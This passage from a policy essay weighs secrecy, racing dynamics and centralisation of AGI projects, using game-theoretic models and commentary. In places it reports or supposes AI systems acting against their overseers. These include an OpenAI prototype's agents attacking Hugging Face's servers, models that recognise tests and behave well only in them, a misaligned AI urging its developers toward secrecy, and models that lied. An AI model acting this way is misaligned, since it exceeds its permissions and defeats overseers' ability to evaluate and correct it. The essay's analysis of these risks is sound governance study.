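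Kokotajlo estimated that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety of the latest models. If each reviewer had an independent 1% chance of noticing a particular fault, thirty reviewers would have a 26% chance of finding it, and three hundred would have a 95% chance. But reviewers who run similar tests tend to miss the same things, and if a system can recognise tests and behave well in them, adding more testers may hardly help. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that a misaligned system would have a reason to persuade its developers to keep it secret, since fewer people would be studying it.

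Releasing the model would bring in the most reviewers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed also requiring that the model be publicly available for at least 90 days first. But a public release would give criminals access too, and ordinary customers might never encounter a fault that appears only when the model is running AI research inside the company.

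Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", in a statement that OpenAI (2026) published with its first account of the attack. He said his company had long held this view.

### Would disclosure speed up American rivals?

Even if the Chinese government already knew about an American AGI project, other American companies might not. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that these companies spied on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project. The commenter thought Kokotajlo's proposals for openness could help competitors considerably. Competitors could get the usual hints about research and help with fundraising, and they could also train their own models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation.

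One reply to this objection was that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on anyway. The public hears the same rumours, but can dismiss them as hype because no credible source has confirmed them. If so, secrecy delays a public response more than it delays competitors.

The reply also said that the main question was whether a company spends more on safety when its American rivals are further behind. Suppose disclosure shortens the leader's lead by two months. If the leader would have spent its whole lead on safety, it loses two months of safety work. If it would have spent a quarter of its lead on safety and the rest on a better model, it loses half a month of safety work, which the extra reviewers might make up for.

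Another comment pointed out that requiring everyone to share information could hurt careful companies more than reckless ones, because developers that protect their secrets well may also be more careful about safety. Sharing could also speed up the whole field, or slow it down by making research less profitable. The commenter didn't consider any of these effects very strong, and still thought that transparency would probably increase spending on safety.

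### Would disclosure spread power?

Some readers doubted that telling the public would prevent a concentration of power. One argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system has all the power, however kind they are. In this reader's view, the president could take control if the developers told him, and the government could take over or subvert any democratic process they tried to set up instead. The reader also thought that no existing procedure could combine the wishes of all humanity into a set of goals for an AI.

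Kokotajlo accepted that the same small group would make the decisions even without secrecy, but he thought it would hear a wider range of views. He also thought a secret seizure of power would be less likely if the rest of society knew what was happening. Public knowledge would help prevent one only if courts, legislatures or voters could still intervene. To prevent the kind of coup that Stix and colleagues describe, they would need to know not only the model's test scores but also who could use it without supervision and what instructions it had.

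### Could a company hide a sudden jump in capability?

AI companies need a lot of money, and it is hard to raise money or attract customers with a product nobody knows about. A company that doesn't release its best model may lose business to a rival that does. Secrecy would also be harder if developers had to train AGI on millions of interactions with customers, which Kokotajlo said might be necessary. He still expected secrecy to be feasible if AGI arrived within a few years, and said he would be glad to be wrong.

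A company could meet its need for revenue by selling an older model while the new one does research. Stix and colleagues expect that income from selling access could eventually be small compared with what a company might gain by using its best AI itself. The company could also sell the new model to only a few customers. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under consideration is to offer advanced systems for business, scientific and mathematical uses without releasing their full capabilities to the public. Mills had earlier reported that employees feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release.

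Once AI speeds up AI research, a delay in disclosure will hide more progress than past trends suggest. One of Kokotajlo's readers thought that AGI wouldn't be much of a secret because progress is so predictable. If a company were several months ahead, outsiders could guess that its models had better memories, made fewer things up and could work on longer tasks. Such guesses work only while progress continues at its usual pace.

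OpenAI has already shown that a company can run a large public business and keep a more capable model to itself. The prototype in the Hugging Face incident was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI first mentioned it publicly when it explained the attack. An intelligence explosion would be a much bigger secret than a single prototype, and the company would depend on far more AI workers. Those workers could expose the project, even though they don't go home or talk to journalists and the company can record what they do. OpenAI's agents gave themselves away by attacking another company, whose investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

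## The case that several projects at once are more dangerous than one

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Far fewer developers work at the frontier, but they include at least the eight American and Chinese companies named earlier. Some people think eight projects are more dangerous than one even if each is as careful as a single project would be, because any of them could fail. Others worry more that competition makes every project less careful.

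### Repeated chances of failure

Suppose each project that builds AGI has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* projects causes a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, this is 19% for four projects and 34% for eight.

A reader commenting on Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some aligned AIs and some misaligned ones. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. The commenter wanted a single, tightly controlled process that inspects each ball, uses any aligned AI for alignment research, and draws again only when the urn contains a larger share of aligned AIs.

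The total risk depends on how many generations of models the projects train, as well as on how many projects there are. A single project that trains eight generations, each with an independent 5% risk, runs a total risk of 34%, the same as eight projects that each train one. Merging projects therefore reduces the total risk only if the merged project trains fewer generations in total or trains each one more carefully.

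The argument also assumes that one bad AI does more harm than a good AI can prevent. The commenter thought that if one group tried to destroy humanity and an equally well-resourced group tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. People die easily, and an AI might gain control just by threatening a few of them. On this view, an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one doesn't help much.

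Real projects don't fail independently, because they train similar kinds of model. If they all rely on the same safety technique, a flaw in it could make them all fail, and eight projects would then be hardly riskier than one. The total risk would also be lower if the first safe AGI could stop later, unsafe projects. The table shows how much these two effects matter when each project has a 5% risk. The last column assumes that projects finish one after another and that each safe AGI has a 50% chance of stopping all the projects after it.

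| Projects | Independent failures | Half the risk comes from a shared flaw | All the risk comes from a shared flaw | Safe AGIs may stop later projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| 4 | 19% | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| 8 | 34% | 21% | 5% | 9% |

If the first safe AGI were certain to stop all later projects, only the first project's risk would count, and the total would stay at 5%. But stopping every other developer might mean seizing or destroying their chips, or at least controlling who may use them. The commenter considered most effective defences to be forms of centralisation. A safe project could also help by giving away its alignment methods, and supporters of several projects place much more hope in this. The commenter thought a shared solution had a 75% chance of meaningfully reducing catastrophic risk, but doubted that companies would share such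 valuable secrets.

Developers that hide their safety methods from each other are less likely to share a flaw, which makes their failures more independent and raises the total risk. They also can't copy each other's successful methods, which may keep *p* higher than necessary.

The same arithmetic applies to theft. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If it split its effort across three projects, its chance against each might fall to one in three, but its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70%. The projects would need similar capabilities for this to matter, since stealing a much weaker model is worth less.

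All these figures treat *p* as fixed. If competition raised *p* from 5% to 10%, four hurried projects would be about as dangerous as eight careful ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several projects can be dangerous even if the people running them all want what is best for everyone, because they may disagree about what that is. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg considered groups in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing details of a dangerous virus. Each member goes ahead if they think the step would do more good than harm. A harmful step is therefore taken if even one member mistakenly judges that it would do more good than harm. They called this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what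 the item is worth.

In their mathematical model, the step has a true value *V*, and each of *N* actors sees *V* plus a random error. Suppose *V* is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 75% with eight.

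This formula has the same form as the one for the urn, but the two arguments describe different dangers. The urn argument applies even if every developer agrees that building AGI carries a 5% risk and knowingly accepts it. The unilateralist's curse applies when developers disagree about a step. For example, seven developers might decide that letting a model design its successor unsupervised is too dangerous, and the eighth might do it anyway.

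A similar problem arises when a plan needs everyone's consent. If each of eight developers independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a pause, the chance that all eight agree is 43%.

One remedy is to pool the evidence. If the four actors in the example average their estimates, their errors partly cancel out, and the chance that they wrongly go ahead falls from about 50% to about 2%. Secrecy prevents this. Suppose a company runs an experiment with alarming results and quietly drops its plan. Its rivals don't see the results or even know that another company considered the plan and rejected it.

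Pooling might not always work. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the actors may be unable to identify one another, that people who have seen the same facts can still disagree, and that the evidence may be dangerous to share. For example, a developer who warns rivals about a risky training method in full detail also teaches them the method.

Actors who can't communicate can compensate by becoming more cautious. Each actor can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because only then does its own decision make a difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, when good and bad steps are equally common, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates more than 1. With the threshold of 1, four actors would take the harmful step in the example about 9% of the time instead of 50%. But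 this requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are, and the others to follow the same rule. A secret project makes that count unreliable, and nobody can check whether it follows the rule.

Secrecy can also protect against the curse if the harmful step is disclosing something. Anyone who knows a secret might decide to reveal it, so it's safer if fewer people know.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which both effects may have occurred. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat, and he might have kept quiet if he had known more about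 the German programme.

How much the curse matters for AI depends on how independent the developers' mistakes are. If they all trust the same misleading safety test, they'll all make the same mistake, and adding developers won't raise the risk much. Pooling their evidence won't help much either. The model also assumes that actors care only about the common good. An AI company may take a step because it would be profitable, which would make it more likely to go ahead than the model predicts.

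Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history doesn't clearly support their advice to defer to the group, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this up as an objection. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that past societies had other ways of discouraging independent action, perhaps too strongly. The historical record is also a poor guide to AGI if a single mistake could be irreversible.

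### The race model

Competition can also make each project more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Bostrom later cited this model in his paper on openness.

Each team has a capability *c*, which is how quickly it could build the AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

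A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the second team has two options:

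- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team.
- It can reduce its own safety level to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it a slightly higher score than the leader. It then wins, which is worth about *s* − *D*.

Overtaking pays only if *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants its AI to be as safe as possible but also wants to win, so it chooses *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

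If *e* is 1 and *D* is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If *D* is 0.5 instead, the probability falls to 50%. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. If *e* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster falls to 60%.

One unit of *D* is the delay that complete safety would cause. In the earlier example, a project needed six months to install its controls, so a 3-month lead is *D* = 0.5 and a 12-month lead is *D* = 2. At full enmity, the leak in that example would raise the probability of disaster from zero to 50%.

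### What more teams and more information do

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, talent and resources matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners. They then compared three situations, which differ in what the teams know. With μ = 4 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

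| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because they tend to reduce the lead. With these numbers, the average gap between the top two teams is about 1.3 when there are two teams and about 0.7 when there are five.

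More teams can be safer, though, when each team knows only its own capabilities. Weak teams then take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. If μ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought merging teams would usually help, because splitting them up would be useful only in very specific situations.

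Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information made the race more dangerous, which they called the "curse of too much information". A strong team that knows only its own capability can assume that it's probably well ahead, so it takes precautions. If it learns that a rival is close behind, it cuts those precautions to stay in front. High risk therefore requires only that the top two teams be close together when capabilities are public, whereas every team must be weak when each knows only its own.

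The finding supports keeping each team's capabilities secret, but it doesn't show that teams should hide safety research from each other or hide their projects from the public. The finding also depends on enmity. If *e* and μ are both 0.5, keeping capabilities private raises the risk with two teams from 67% to 78%. Armstrong and colleagues added in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to agree to slow down.

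In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers as close to its safest case, in which teams don't know their own capabilities. Researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Frontier developers in 2026 know much more about their own capabilities. According to the 2013 model, OpenAI's decision to publish its log-perplexity figures could make close rivals race harder.

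Several simplifications make the model's results extreme. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that the teams race only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes μ as roughly how hard it is to build the AI compared with how hard it is to make it fully safe. Nobody knows this ratio for AGI, so the percentages in the table aren't forecasts.

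### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the 2013 model. In their version, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win, but not certain to. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

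e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. Suppose the first state is ahead by 0.1. If *m* is 1, it wins about 52% of the time, if *m* is 6 about 65% of the time, and if *m* is 50 almost always. As *m* approaches infinity, the results become the same as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Luck usually makes the race safer. If cutting corners hardly improves a state's chance of winning, it has little reason to take the risk.

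Luck also changes the finding about information. A state that is far behind competes less if capabilities are public, because it can see that it probably won't catch up. If they're private, it may cut corners for fear of being behind. Public information still makes close rivals race harder, but this effect weakens quickly as *m* falls. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private only when *m* is above about 6.

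Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated these effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States couldn't check the claim, and its air force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the country rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the rush. The launch of the Sputnik satellite the same year as Khrushchev's boast instead gave the United States information that sped up its efforts. It showed that the country was behind in space, but not far behind, and made the government give its own delayed satellite project priority again. The first American satellite was launched four months after Sputnik.

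These cases show how the model could apply to real races, but they don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile example also fits only partly. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead. A model in which teams race because they fear they are behind doesn't explain why the United States kept building missiles.

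For AI, a lot depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a project gets closer to success. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so spending more on the project might have achieved little. By 1942 scientists were much less uncertain, and the United States was spending heavily. If AI follows the same pattern, sharing information about capabilities would be safer early on and more dangerous near the end, which is similar to Bostrom's view of openness. AI companies can already predict fairly well that more computing power will improve a model, which suggests that the race is quite decisive. But Pachocki's uncertainty about which abilities will appear next suggests that it is less so.

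Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets less of the benefit from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them, and the total risk rises. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because a developer doesn't have to win the race for its AI to cause harm. An OpenAI prototype, for example, attacked Hugging Face.

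### Developers who fall behind

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead always makes the race safer or leaves the risk unchanged. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states use a new technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when rivals are very hostile, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model. A government that expects to lose, and would find losing intolerable, has little reason to avoid the gamble.

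A company that is slightly behind may try again with its next model, but a state that believes a hostile rival is about to gain overwhelming power may take risks it would otherwise avoid. This matters for the argument that secrecy protects a lead, because secrecy could make the danger worse if it leads that state to overestimate how far behind it is.

A leader could try to persuade the laggard not to race. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the rewards of being first are high, this kind of agreement prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

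Experiments suggest that falling behind affects people in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants compete in a simplified AI race. Their measured attitudes to risk didn't significantly predict how often they chose the unsafe option once the experimenters accounted for race position and the earlier course of the game. Their choices depended more on whether they were behind, what their rivals did and how they had started. Some kept choosing the unsafe option even when it put them at substantial risk.

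*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a closely related game. In each round, a company can choose Safe, which costs something and moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward by 1.5. The players don't know how many rounds there will be, and the company in front at the end wins a prize. The winner may then suffer a setback, which is more likely the more often it chose Unsafe. Frontier language models played the game with more extreme strategies than people did.

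These games leave out the danger that worries people most about AGI, a catastrophe that harms everyone. In the games, a setback hurts only the careless company, much as in the earlier race model in *To regulate or not* (2019). A real company has less reason to be careful than the players did, because others would share the harm from a catastrophe, including companies that had taken precautions. On the other hand, players may be less careful because losing a round in a laboratory kills no one.

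The experiment on falling behind led to a recommendation for more transparency and monitoring. This seems to contradict the 2013 model, but the effect of transparency may depend on what companies disclose. A company may cut its precautions if it learns that its rival is two months behind, but feel able to keep them if it learns that its rival has strict precautions.

### Whether the developers have to race

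The models assume that everyone enters the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. It argues that this reasoning is wrong because it overstates the benefits of winning and leaves out the chance that one country's racing will lead its opponents to race too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and a moratorium. A country that wins safely gets 1, and a country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Racing reduces the chance of avoiding disaster to 0.85. If a disaster is worth nothing, racing is worth only 0.85 on average, even if it guarantees victory. When *W* is 0.1, losing safely is worth 0.9, so it is better than racing. When *W* is 0.9, losing safely is worth only 0.1, and racing looks much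 more attractive. *W* plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model, and supporters of a race mostly argue that *W* is large.

Waiting is also more attractive if it makes AI safer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety grows with time as 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is time and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 per year, one year of learning gives a safety level of 39%, and four years give 86%. The basic model has only two players, who learn equally fast and can't learn faster by spending more on safety research. Real developers can, and some spend more than others. A company that considers itself the most careful might also use that as a reason to build AGI first.

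Any agreement not to race depends on how well developers can see what the others are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research by any company adds to a danger they all share, and rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing is likely to make developers more secretive. If several companies agreed to pause and one secretly carried on, a six-month delay would give it a six-month head start before the others noticed, and each company would know this when deciding whether to sign.

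## The case for keeping several projects

If AI developers race each other, a government could end the race by merging them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes a US commission that in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued that AI shouldn't be left to oligarchs. But a state could own several companies and still run them separately.

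*Should there be just one western AGI project*, by Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how centralisation would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. They use "centralisation" to mean that only one project does pretraining, either because the government merges the developers or because it shuts down all but the leader. "Western" mostly means American, since they assume that only the United States and China could build AGI soon.

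### Racing

Merging the American projects would probably reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one large project can compete too. A government could also slow a race between companies through regulation, for example by requiring a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model.

The effect of a single American project on the race with China is unclear. A project with all the American chips might move faster and build a longer lead, which it could later use to pause. But it might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies, and China might respond by centralising its own work or trying to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. If the United States started six months ahead, and pooling its chips sped it up by four months while China's response sped China up by six, the lead would shrink to four months.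 A government that had set up the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

### Power concentration

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that one project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any single company does now, and no Western competitor. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because the president can't be deeply involved in many projects at once. These advantages would make an AI-enabled coup easier.

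It is less clear how much more a single project would concentrate power. A few companies might end up with most of it anyway, and a government could limit a single project's power with laws, such as ones that forbid it to lobby or invest in the media and require it to let many companies sell its models. But a government can repeal these laws, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals.

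They also mention a possible exception. If American companies would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate China, a slower single project might leave power more evenly divided between the two countries.

### Information security

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. Hadshar and Davidson think that its weights would be harder to steal, but that foreign states would also try harder to steal them and might start earlier. A big enough project might even be easier to infiltrate. In an example from the discussion of the note, three companies with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, so a spy has more than three times as many people to approach.

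Better security would stop less capable thieves more reliably than more capable ones. Centralisation is therefore more likely to keep weights away from terrorists than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

A critic replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One answer was that each project only needs to be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. On this view, the government could probably bring two to five projects to SL4, RAND's second-highest security level, and maybe to SL5, the highest.

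### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, and their strongest opinion is that nobody should be very confident centralisation would be good. They think the number of projects matters less than whether a single project is well designed or several projects are well regulated.

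In a later comment that appears to be his, Davidson wrote that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. This suggests that a second project brings much of the benefit of competition, while each further project intensifies the race. By that standard, eight frontier developers may already be too many.

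### How rivals can check each other

Rivals have the technical skill to notice when something is wrong with a competitor's system, and a commercial reason to say so. If a company gave its model a secret loyalty, an outside expert might find it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face, which is not a frontier developer, announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. If the two had been departments of one project, Hugging Face might have had less reason to go public. But fierce competition can also make it easier for a chief executive to justify skipping internal controls.

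Companies may also compete on safety, which people in the field call a race to the top. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or build safer systems because customers want them. Davidson argued that one responsible company could help everyone by sharing a solution to alignment, by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, or by showing that careful development can be profitable. The critic who had compared AGI projects to draws from an urn estimated that such evidence, if produced, would have a 30% chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk, and that showing careful development can be profitable, if it happened, would have a 20% chance.

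Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The single project leaves a 60% chance that nobody has an aligned AI, while having five guarantees that somebody does, although the other three may have misaligned systems. Davidson thought that good projects would outweigh bad ones for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

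The evidence for a race to the top is mixed. The same critic had seen no evidence of one in the previous year. Companies had shared little safety research that was useful in products, and some had published no safety policy at all. The critic later pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. Customers would also have trouble choosing the safer product if a misaligned model behaved well in everyday use.

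Events in the autumn of 2026 were more encouraging. The heads of rival companies backed Amodei within days of his call for slower progress, and developers then agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). But both steps followed the Hugging Face attack and an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, so competition may have had little to do with them. Cooperation between competitors can also conflict with antitrust law. Townhall, an opinion outlet, welcomed the agreement but dismissed the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as dubious.

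Competition also widens access to AI, because it pushes companies to sell their best models. One commenter described how it could instead deter them from selling. Suppose it costs $10 million to start selling a model, and a lone seller would make $100 million. If several companies sell, competition drives prices down to the cost of running the models, and each loses its $10 million. Expecting this, they might all decide not to sell. The commenter thought this unlikely, partly because the first company to sell would have an advantage, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

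### Why a state project might be more secretive

A single project would have less reason to show anyone its best model. It could sell weaker models at monopoly prices and use the strongest for its own research, which would lengthen the disclosure gap. With government funding, it might not need customers. It would also have no western competitor whose staff could say what was technically possible. The officials who would normally investigate it might see its secrets as military secrets.

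Foreign governments would probably still know that the project existed. Davidson thought the decision to centralise would itself push China to race harder and try harder to steal the weights, even if American models were no more capable than before. It would show that the United States considered AGI important enough to reorganise a whole industry. A commenter objected that the government might centralise to make AI safe, not to beat China, and that China might then react differently. The reply was that a safety motive seemed much less likely, given how much political rhetoric was already about beating China.

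The White House has since linked Genesis, its AI initiative, to the Manhattan Project. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic version of his Financial Times column, Tooze calls the comparison unhelpful because the main actors today are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, not scientists, soldiers or officials. A rival government may take the comparison more literally.

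### Arguments for one project

One objection to Hadshar and Davidson's analysis is that centralisation would slow AI progress a lot, and that this would be good because it would leave more time to solve alignment. They had listed bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it might shrink the lead over China. A reader who credited the point to John Wentworth agreed that a single project would be much slower.

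Commenters discussed nuclear fusion as a test case. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs. One commenter said progress slowed drastically after supporters of large tokamaks, reactors that confine hot gas with magnets, won most of the government funding. Another thought fusion was too hard before better magnets and electronics existed, and that this difficulty had caused the centralisation. The case therefore doesn't settle much about whether centralisation slows progress. Hadshar and Davidson's side replied that bureaucracy slows useful safety work along with everything else.

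A single project would also be easier to pause. If its researchers saw early signs of scheming, they could stop and investigate without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake them, and fewer people would have to agree to the pause.

The balance also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, because it matters little which humans hold power if they all lose it to AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher. Suppose that centralising would halve this risk but add 8 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. For someone who starts from a 10% risk of catastrophe, centralising removes 5 points of risk and adds 8, so they should prefer several projects. For someone who starts from 40%, it removes 20 points and adds 8, so they should prefer one. Hadshar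 and Davidson also expect centralising to reduce misalignment risk less than its supporters do, because they think a faster race with China would cancel out much of the gain.

A compromise would centralise only the most dangerous part of the work. Hadshar and Davidson had suggested a version of this themselves. A single project would pretrain the models, test them for catastrophic risks and do whatever further training the tests required. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and compete to sell them. The companies couldn't race to train bigger models, and the project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use its AI for lobbying. But the project would still get the newest models first, including AI agents for its own research, and no one has shown that a ban on using them for anything else would work.

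Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on centralisation but proposes safeguards in case it happens. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. Employees could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and the people measuring the risk would work separately from those managing it. Urgent warnings would go directly to the most senior leaders, as they do in a US intelligence system called CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. These safeguards would help honest leaders hear bad news, but they are less reassuring if the leaders themselves can't be trusted. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring such checks once it had enormous power.

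Some people support a single project because they think it is inevitable and would rather plan it well. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it's inevitable, even if training becomes very expensive. If AGI costs each project $100 billion to train and brings in $250 billion in total, two projects can split the revenue and still make a profit, though three can't.

### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that several democracies share one project, so that no single country controls it. It models the project on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. Its definition of AGI is stricter than usual, since the system must also do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought compared the project with three alternatives.

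| Alternative | Possible advantages of an international project | Possible disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limits any one country's power; may have a longer lead | More bureaucracy; harder to keep secure |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing; more time to manage risks | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| A global project led by the UN | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

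The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later, including China. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stayed out but complied would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that didn't comply would lose all AI-related trade.

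Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would have 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them and complying countries 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale in stages. Companies could buy shares but not votes. With its majority, the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the requirement for founders' consent, so the United States could overrule all eight other founders with the support of newer members holding about 15% of the votes.

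The physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights so that at least six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock them. It could do this with Shamir's Secret Sharing, in which the project picks a random polynomial of degree 5 whose value at zero is the key and gives each founder a different point on it. Any six points determine the polynomial and reveal the key, but five are consistent with every possible key. This protection weakens once the founders unlock the weights to run the model, because whoever controls the data centre may then be able to copy the weights. Forethought also concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches.

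Sharing a project among governments makes its methods harder to keep secret. According to a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat gave its members all its technical information. An AGI project could share less, but each additional government that knows its methods could leak them or use them at home.

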